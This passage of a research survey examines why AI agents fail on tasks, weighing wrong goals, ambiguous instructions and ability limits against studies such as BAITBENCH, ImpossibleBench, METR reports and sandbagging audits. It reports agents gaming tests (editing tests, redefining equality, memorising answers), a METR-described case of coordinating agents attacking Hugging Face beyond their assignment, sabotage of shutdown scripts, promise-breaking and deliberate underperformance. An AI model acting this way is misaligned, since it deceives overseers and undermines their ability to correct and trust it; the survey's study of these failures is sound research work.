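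A reward is misspecified if it ranks behaviour differently from the way its authors would. Let *V* be the value that the authors would place on a behaviour and *R* the reward that it earns. The reward is misspecified if there are two behaviours *a* and *b* for which

$$R(a) > R(b) \quad \text{but} \quad V(a) < V(b)$$

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) mentions the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the boat learned to circle at speed collecting powerups instead of finishing the race. The learning worked, because the reward favoured circling. In a harmless recent case, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins, so the models learned to mention them.

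A goal is mislearned when the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else that went along with it in training. In the standard example, from 2022, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping competently over the obstacles. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so the training scores could not have shown which goal the agent had learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this example as a case of the right output for the wrong reason.

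An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different actions. Suppose the migration agent finds that a stale copy of the customer table from 2019 is blocking the move to the new system. The instruction "Don't touch customer records" could cover every copy or only the live data. Even an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the company wants could delete the old copy, and so could a human contractor.

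Correcting the reward would have helped the boat, and training on levels with the coin in different places would have helped the CoinRun agent. The company can fix its ambiguous sentence without any training.

A flawed reward can cause harm long after a language model has been trained. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests. A model that cheats on them presumably learned to do so in training, where cheating was rewarded.

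### Hacks that appear in only some runs

Evidence that an agent has a wrong goal usually consists of four signs: its errors lean in the same direction, it carries them out competently, they serve an identifiable score or goal, and they change when the incentive changes. Random errors should rarely show these signs, because a random error in a program usually breaks it and almost never makes a failing test pass. However, each of the four signs is hard to interpret in some cases.

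It would be natural to expect a wrong goal to produce the same failure in every run. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found that it need not. They gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks that each contained an optional shortcut. In one task, the agent had to predict a number *y* from 50 measurements *x*, with many samples coming from the same source, such as a user:

$$y = \beta \cdot x + b_{\text{user}} + \text{noise}$$

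The measurements predict the first part but contain no information about the fixed offset $b_{\text{user}}$. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can work out each user's offset from the training data and reuse it on the public test. This method gets an excellent public score but fails on a hidden test with new users.

AI judges classified 57% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5, which often didn't get far enough to log an experiment, to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. The same agent often hacked in one run and worked honestly in another on a task with the same structure. If an agent has a 57% chance of hacking in each run, three runs will include both hacked and honest results 74% of the time. An investigator would be wrong to conclude from such a mixture that the failure was bad luck.

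"Pointing the same way" should therefore mean that the errors favour the same thing when they occur. On the two tasks that asked for a number, every hacked run did worse on the hidden test than on the public one. The median gap in prediction error was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw both scores before they classified the runs, though, so the gap partly reflects their decisions.

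A more serious problem is that half the runs used a prompt that only told the agent to optimise the public score. Looking up the offsets is a reasonable way to do that, so some of these "hacks" may be literal obedience to a poor instruction. The other half used a prompt that warned against such shortcuts, including overlap between the users in the two sets. The hacking rate was still 54% with the warning, compared with 60% without it. The runs with the warning are much better evidence, because an agent that takes the shortcut after being warned is unlikely to have misunderstood the request.

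### One purpose and many methods

A wrong goal can also cause errors that don't resemble each other. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that involved large existing programs, but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems.

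The agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it; redefined "equal" so that every comparison came out true; counted how often the test had called the program and varied the answer accordingly; or recognised the particular test and returned the answer needed to pass. In a version with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

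Across GPT-5's runs, the errors in the code look scattered, but they all made an impossible test pass. They share this effect partly because Zhong and colleagues counted only passes as cheating, but random errors can't explain how often the tests passed.

Agents also switch methods when one stops working. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. An agent only repeating its earlier actions would have less reason to look for another method.

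However, an agent that forgets a rule can also get a higher score. One METR task allowed only a small set of operations for building a language model. Models often used forbidden ones and scored very well, but METR left the task out of its main count because it couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule. Cheating and forgetting are hard to tell apart whenever a rule makes a task harder, as the ban on touching customer records may in the migration.

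### Clumsy cheating and honest incompetence

Agents can pursue a wrong goal badly, so competence is a less reliable sign of a wrong goal than it seems. METR found that many of o3's attempts at reward hacking failed. On one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, although none existed. METR counted this as hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it's debatable whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

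An honest agent that lacks ability can also look like a cheat. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests used the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as

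$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. Among the runs with the largest gaps (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program.

Some of these programs were plainly hacks, including a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly builds every feature and can't make them work together will also have a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of ability caused much of the problem. The gap probably reflects both cheating and lack of ability, so its growth with program size isn't good evidence that longer tasks make agents cheat more.

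### When the believed reward changes

Højmark and colleagues tested whether behaviour follows the incentive. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

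The model was a version of o3 saved late in its reinforcement learning. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a much smaller difference. Before any documents, the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time, so the documents mainly made it honest when it had learned from them that the grader rewards honesty.

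This is the best evidence of the four marks, because the other explanations don't predict it. Both copies had the same task, with the same difficulty and context length. Unclear instructions are also a poor explanation, since the documents stated what the leadership wanted and the model did the opposite. But neither copy of o3 had received safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that the public used.

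The mark also misses wrong goals that don't involve a grader. The CoinRun agent never represented a grader and would run right whatever anyone taught it about rewards. To expose a goal like that, a researcher has to change the thing the agent pursues, for example by putting the end of the level on the left.

### How often agents hack

In METR's 2025 tests, the rate of reward hacking varied widely by task. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. METR suggests that hacking is more common on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also be harder.

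The 2026 figures are higher, at least on difficult tasks. According to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assignment, deceived their operators or both. Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode programming benchmark.

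In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. As a result, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating runs. The estimate was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were left out. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so part of what looks like limited ability on long tasks is cheating on tasks the model might have been able to solve.

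In the cybersecurity tests described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs, sometimes by several methods in one run. It found no clear relationship between cheating and ability, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

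None of these rates measures how often wrong goals cause failures in ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues made their tasks impossible to complete honestly, and Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in theirs. These tests can show that a model will cheat under such conditions, but the 0.7% on HCAST may be closer to how often o3 cheated when tasks weren't designed to encourage it.

It is also unclear whether the models know they are cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes". Prasad and colleagues found signs of awareness in at least 88% of clearly hacked runs for six of their seven agents, but a model may know it is taking a shortcut without knowing that the shortcut is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented its shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacked runs.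 When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, and some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules.

### How much clearer instructions help

If ambiguity causes the cheating, clearer instructions should stop it. The table shows what happened when researchers made theirs stricter.

| Test | Model | Hacking with the looser prompt | Hacking with the stricter prompt |
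|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, large programs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, large programs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Prasad and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 73% |
| METR, optimising a program | o3 | 80% | 70% |

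The rows from Zhong and colleagues are for tests that contradicted each other. On the short problems, the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It was impossible to do both, so a model that cheated was still obeying half of the request. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and GPT-5 then almost never cheated. Ambiguity is a good explanation for GPT-5's cheating here, but o3 still cheated a third of the time with the strictest prompt.

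The stricter prompt made little difference on the large programs. METR's result for o3 is similar. Hacking remained common with every prompt METR tried, and the hacking rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the differences between prompts may well be due to chance.

The models were not necessarily determined to pass by any means. In the main experiment on the large programs, an agent that failed had to keep submitting. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A company could similarly give its migration agent an approved way to report that a table of customer records is blocking the work.

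If a model still cheats after being explicitly told not to, ambiguous instructions can't be the main cause. If it stops, the cause is less certain, because the original instructions may have been ambiguous, or the model may have had a preference for passing that was weaker than its tendency to obey.

Ambiguity can also be mistaken for sampling randomness. If an instruction has two readings and the model picks one in 15 of 20 runs and the other in 5, the results vary although the agent acts sensibly in every run. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, add that a model may vary because it is indifferent, having no preference among the options. To exclude both causes, they wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked each one 20 times. An AI judge sorted the answers into incompatible positions, and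 the researchers calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that take position *k*. The quantity $e^H$ is then the effective number of positions. A split of 15 to 5 gives 1.75, and complete agreement gives 1.

The models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06, so sampling rarely made them contradict themselves on these questions. But these were single questions, and an agent in a long run has many more chances to diverge. Models that researchers had trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour were less consistent. A model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible kinds of answer when asked 20 times who it was. A high rate of bad behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has a stable bad goal.

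### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Over several days, the agents divided the work and passed their findings to others before their own runs ended.

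A mistake in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. An agent could be in more than one category. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

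Unlucky sampling might explain why one agent first tried something forbidden, but not why hundreds then worked towards the same end for days. Forgotten instructions don't explain it either. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent acknowledged that it was outside the task but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Inability to complete the task matters only as a trigger, since an agent that only lacked the skill would have failed and stopped.

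The agents' goal is harder to identify. Some risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which they would not have done if they had cared only about their own scores. But several of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Imitation probably also contributed. More than 90% of the agents that had been using the message board before the attack joined in, at least briefly, which resembles how accepted cheats spread in Vaid's experiments.

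The agents still observed some limits. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had found out early how to produce the answers their tasks required, and they could have submitted these and passed, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. Their behaviour followed the incentive they believed in, as the promise-breaking did in the o3 experiment.

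This remains an interpretation because there was no comparison group. METR had no access to the main internal model involved, so it couldn't rerun the agents with a correct description of the scorer or with tasks they could solve. Either rerun would have shown more about the agents' motives than their written reasoning did.

### Shutdown resistance

Researchers have studied much the same shutdown resistance in models and disagreed about whether it reveals a wrong goal. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of problems to work through and an instruction to allow a shutdown. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, the models often sabotaged the shutdown script to keep working, which looks like self-preservation.

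In response to an earlier report of this behaviour, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed that the instructions were unclear. The model had to solve the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them, without being told which took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model requested mathematics problems one at a time. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down.

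Without any earlier instruction about shutdown, the model made that next request immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. It did so in 84% with an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 100% when the instruction also gave the shutdown priority over everything else. These numbers overstate the resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other action as non-compliance, including a harmless attempt to hand in the answers early. With the priority instruction, there were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%.

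They also tested for a survival drive, which should produce more resistance when the stakes for the model are higher and should persist after the work is done. With the clear instruction, Gemini complied every time, even when told that the shutdown would erase it and a newer model would replace it. Without the clear instruction, it still complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs of each version.

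However, the team that first reported the resistance also tried its own clearer instructions, and these reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried that team's wording in their test and found that it worked less well than their own. Compliance therefore depends on the exact wording, and a user can't know in advance which wording is clear enough.

Another reply is that the original instruction wasn't very ambiguous, because most people told to allow a shutdown would understand that they shouldn't disable it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite the model's written reasoning as evidence that it was confused. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was told to allow the shutdown but didn't, this reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. That makes confusion more plausible, though a model can also use "this may be a puzzle" as an excuse for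 what it was inclined to do anyway.

The most important objection is that an explicit priority can suppress a motive, so an agent's compliance doesn't show that the motive was never there. An agent can't finish its task once it is off, so nearly any task gives it some reason to avoid a shutdown, even without a survival instinct. The ambiguity explanation relies on the same reasoning. An instruction about shutdown removes the conflict in that one case, but the next obstacle may be a missing permission or a human reviewer that the instructions don't mention.

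Members of both teams attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, but they still disagree about how worrying that is. If users can reliably overrule the drive with a one-sentence instruction, the problem is mostly how to write good instructions. But critics of the ambiguity explanation expect the drive to grow with more training on long tasks, in which case such an instruction may not be enough to overrule it.

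The evidence for self-preservation in this experiment is weak. Ambiguity and a drive to finish are both plausible explanations, and they can work together if unclear wording permits two readings and the drive favours the one that lets the agent continue. A researcher could separate their effects with pairs of equally unclear instructions, where the more natural reading allows the agent to finish in one and requires it to stop in the other. A model that is only confused should make about as many mistakes on both, while a model with a drive to finish should mostly make mistakes that let it continue.

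## Limits of ability

An agent can have the right goal and a clear instruction and still delete the customer records, because it doesn't know what else disappears with the old address table. A capability limit is a failure of this sort: the model lacks the knowledge, planning or judgement that the task needs, however often it tries. The quantity that matters is

$$p = P(\text{success} \mid \text{clear instructions, clean context, full effort})$$

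If an agent's success rate rises a lot after someone rewrites the instructions or clears the history, lack of ability was not the main obstacle, but it probably was if the rate stays close to zero. Full effort is the hardest condition to check, because a model can have an ability and not use it.

### What an agent can lack

The address table is a case of missing knowledge. An agent with weak planning may know every relevant fact but put the steps in a bad order. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a backup before finishing the data transfer, so nothing is left to restore when the migration fails.

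Weak judgement matters when no rule settles what the agent should do. Suppose the new system has 0.1% fewer rows than the old one. The missing rows could be duplicates or lost customers, and the agent has to decide whether to stop and check. An agent can also manage its time and resources badly, such as by spending most of the night on one slow query.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (January 2026) isolates the effect of weak planning. Its agents answered questions by following links through a network of facts that always contained a path to the answer. Only the method of choosing the next link changed, while the model and the rest of the software stayed the same. When the model took the link that looked best at each step, accuracy fell quickly as the path got longer. Accuracy held up better when the software made the model look ahead to what could follow from each link. The model could evidently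 plan better than its step-by-step choices suggested, so a limit on ability can depend on both the model and its software.

An agent can also choose a good plan and fail to carry it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had models announce which of four types of plan they would follow, and gave each type its own execution procedure. An agent that wrote a plan and then improvised step by step succeeded on 48% of tasks in ALFWorld and 36% in SWE-Bench-Verified. With the separate procedures, success rose to 92% and 44%, so the original ALFWorld score greatly understated what the model could do.

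### Five hypotheses about long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a 2026 post by a researcher with experience at METR, starts from the explanation that models have probably trained mostly on short tasks, because short tasks are easier to make and more of them fit in a fixed computing budget. Its five hypotheses propose what the resulting weakness on long tasks consists of.

Three of the post's explanations are limits of ability. Long tasks may need more judgement or taste, since the maintainability of a large program is harder to score than a ten-line function. (The post groups this with vague task definitions, which can also make an agent with good judgement fail.) Long tasks may also need narrow expertise that is hard to look up. METR avoids long tasks that are just chains of short ones, so its long tasks often draw on specialised fields such as cryptography. The author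 doubts that this explains METR's results, because models know a lot about those fields, but thinks it may explain why agents can't do many large jobs elsewhere. Long tasks also need better management of time and resources, which the author thinks is neglected. Models struggle to judge how long their work takes and often persist with a failing approach.

The hypothesis that long tasks allow more random failures belongs with sampling randomness. The author accepts it as part of the answer, but points out that a simple version can't explain why hazard rates fall in the data or why models have different time horizons in different fields.

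The remaining hypothesis combines self-conditioning, which comes from the agent's own history, with distribution shift. Over a run of tens of millions of tokens, the model encounters situations unlike its training, where it may be less competent. Distribution shift is closer to a limit of ability than self-conditioning is, although a fresh start might remove it.

The list of five doesn't include wrong goals, which is a serious omission given how much METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. It doesn't include limited attention either, although one commenter argues that models get no practice in managing a long context because each training run fits inside one window.

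### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

There are two common ways to score *k* attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

and a benchmark averages these over its tasks.

Suppose agent A succeeds half the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails the rest.

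| | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but succeeded in all of eight attempts on only 25% of the tasks. The second figure would have been 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent had always succeeded on the same 61% of tasks and always failed on the rest. Both figures would fit, for example, an agent that always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and succeeds 48% of the time on the others.

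Agent B's pattern suggests inability, because an agent that lacks a skill will still lack it on the eighth attempt. But other causes can also recur, as o3's cheating did on one METR task and the counting errors did in Serval's ledger. A model that misreads an unclear instruction the same way every time would also produce the same pattern as Agent B.

A's pattern doesn't rule out inability either. An agent that doesn't know which of four commands is safe, and picks one at random each time, has a 90% chance of picking the safe one at least once in eight attempts. For a migration without a backup, success in all eight attempts is the more relevant measure.

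Eight attempts are too few to show that a task is impossible. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails all eight about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

### What "Beyond pass@1" measured

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two versions of the agent software, at a temperature of 0.7, and 23,392 runs were completed. With the standard software, average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

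The decline depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25.

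Khanal and colleagues define reliability as success in every attempt, but their main tables give single-attempt success and partial credit, neither of which can distinguish agent A from agent B. Their measure of variation can't either. It is the variance of success rates across the longer tasks divided by the variance across the shorter ones. The four best models had ratios between 2.4 and 2.6, and the weakest had 0.26, so the researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability.

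However, suppose all tasks of similar length have the same success rate, as for agent A. With three attempts per task, the measured rates then have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/3. For an agent like B, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The 3 cancels in the ratio, which in both cases is

$$\frac{p_{\text{long}}(1-p_{\text{long}})}{p_{\text{short}}(1-p_{\text{short}})}$$

Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of attempts at the shorter tasks and 48.8% at the longer ones. The formula gives 1.26 for this model, matching the reported ratio, and 2.44 for MiniMax M2.5, compared with a reported 2.60. The measure therefore adds little information to the average success rates.

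The researchers also conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. They treat a long task as four short ones, which predicts 33% success for Qwen3 30B, and the model reached only 22%. But DeepSeek V3 did better than the same calculation predicts, reaching 85% instead of 74%.

The best models also "melted down" most often, with DeepSeek V3 doing so in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. An agent counts as melting down when its mix of tools over five calls becomes too varied, with an entropy above 1.711 bits. Four different tools are enough, so an agent that lists a folder, reads two files, edits one and runs a test would count even though it is working normally. The test would also miss an agent stuck on a single tool, which has an entropy of zero. The 19% is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek V3 was confused.

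The other version of the software gave agents a notepad whose contents appeared in every prompt. The notepad helped none of the ten models on the longer tasks and hurt six. If forgotten facts were the main problem, it should have helped. But writing notes used up steps, and the software stopped every run at a fixed number of steps, so the result may only show that the lost steps outweighed the benefit of the notes.

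### HORIZON and its seven labels

Wang and colleagues created HORIZON to study where and why agents fail as tasks get longer. It covers websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a pair of simulated robot arms. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both now well behind the best models. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved, then made them longer by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

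Success fell in all four domains as tasks got longer, usually with a sharp drop at some point. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4%, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. Weak planning is the most plausible explanation in this domain. The model wrote the whole plan before the arms moved, so it had no growing record of commands and results to lose track of. Independent slips don't explain the drop well either, since ten short tasks at GPT-5-mini's initial rate would still all succeed 46% of the time.

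An AI judge then read the failed runs and sorted them into seven categories. The last column of the table lists causes that could produce each label.

| Label | What happened in the run | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings changed, or the agent missed an error | Limit of ability, outside disturbance |
| Instruction | The request was unclear, or the agent missed part of it | Ambiguity, limit of ability |
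| False assumption | The agent treated a guess as a fact | Missing knowledge, weak judgement |
| Planning error | Steps were wrong, missing or out of order | Weak planning, an unlucky draw |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent broke an earlier constraint | Limited attention, wrong goal |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake spread to later steps | Self-conditioning, a wrong value carried forward |
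| Memory limitation | The agent no longer had information it needed | Truncation, a poor summary |

There is no label for an unlucky draw or a wrong goal, so the judge could not report either one, however common it was.

Planning errors made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. The share also varied by domain, from 95% with the robot arms to 37% with operating systems. Two models can appear to fail at the same kind of work for different reasons. On operating-system tasks, GPT-5-mini's failures were mostly labelled as planning errors (58%) and memory limitations (25%), while Claude's were mostly labelled as environment (44%) and instruction (23%).

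Wang and colleagues' breakdown of failures by model doesn't support their conclusion that catastrophic forgetting is one of the dominant bottlenecks. According to that breakdown, forgetting could account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

### Whether the labels identify causes

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had two experts label 40 failed runs and compared the AI judge with one of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

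$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between the two experts and 0.84 between the judge and the expert. If chance agreement were 40%, these would correspond to agreement on 77% and 90% of the runs. That is respectable for a small sample, but two readers can agree on a label and both be wrong about the cause.

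One of the study's examples of catastrophic forgetting closely resembles the migration. A user tells an agent never to touch the payments schema, and during a later clean-up the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables. The transcript could look the same if the agent saw the rule but put the clean-up first, or if it didn't realise that an index counts as part of a schema.

The labels also describe what went wrong at the turning point, which Wang and colleagues call the proximal cause. They acknowledge that a planning failure can stem from a forgotten constraint. The 65% figure therefore doesn't mean that better planning would have prevented 65% of the failures.

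Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite another classification of failures in which poor checking of results was also common in successful runs. HORIZON's failure shares cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents plan badly and succeed anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to change the suspected cause partway through a run and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

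### Ability that a model withholds

A model can also fail a task it is able to do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberately performing worse under evaluation than the model could. A sandbagging model can look exactly like agent B, but it fails because of a goal or a trained habit rather than a limit of ability.

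Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that is sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team confirm that the ability was still there. The other three didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which didn't know which models were sandbagging, read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly. One of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like the result of a real lack of ability.

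The second team did slightly better once it could train the models, getting two of five correct. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task. Training on thousands of examples could teach the skill itself, but one worked answer can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so a large improvement after one example means that most of the ability was already present. Some honest models also improved, so the test shows that a model had unused ability but not that it withheld it on purpose.

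The demonstration also had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. One of the sandbagging models underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

Training as a test for hidden ability goes back to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues. This test normally requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for hard tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* therefore used demonstrations and grades from a weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the sandbagging model learned to write convincing wrong answers. Training it to imitate the weaker model's answers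 before reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance.

Reinforcement learning on just ten checked examples failed for another reason. The model so rarely tried a correct answer that there was almost nothing to reward, a problem known as exploration hacking. A model that doesn't improve after training may therefore still have the ability. According to the summary from MATS, a research training programme, the method works only if the model can't distinguish training from normal use. Otherwise the model can perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

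In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the internal activity of eleven password-locked models and closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance. But the change that worked depended on whether the sandbagging came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and an investigator usually wouldn't know its source.

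All of these models sandbagged because researchers made them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform undetected when told to evade monitoring. The newsletter Transformer quotes an OpenAI researcher who worries that the model already sandbags on safety-related tasks it dislikes, but this worry is not a measurement. A model has no obvious reason to fail a database migration on purpose, so inability is the more likely explanation there.

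### Supplying a plan or a tool

If an agent fails without a plan and succeeds with one, weak planning was probably the obstacle. If it still fails with a correct plan, as models did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the remaining errors have another cause. But a plan can also remind an agent of an instruction it has lost track of, as a migration plan would if it included the line "leave the customer table alone". A fairer test would compare the plan without that line, the line without the plan, and both together.

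An agent may not use a tool it has been given. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) found that agents often failed even though they had already retrieved a useful tool, because they didn't select it or return to it after a wrong step. Suppose the company gives its agent a tool that lists every record linked to a table, and the agent deletes the customers anyway. The agent may never have run the tool. Putting the tool's output directly into the prompt would show whether having the information changes what the agent does.

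*ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by rerunning the agent with a corrected action, notes that the corrected action may not be the earliest cause of the failure, even when the correction works.

Training on the migration requires similar care. If the demonstration shows an agent checking for linked customers before it drops a table, it teaches the fact that the model may have lacked, so later success would not show that the model knew it before training.

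## What splitting error into bias and variance can show

Reminders, corrected plans and extra training each test for one cause of failure. A more general approach is to run the same task many times and measure how much of the error repeats. Statisticians call the part that repeats "bias" and the part that changes between attempts "variance". One group of researchers has argued that this split shows whether AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by behaving erratically, and that on long tasks they fail mostly by behaving erratically.

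### The hot mess theory

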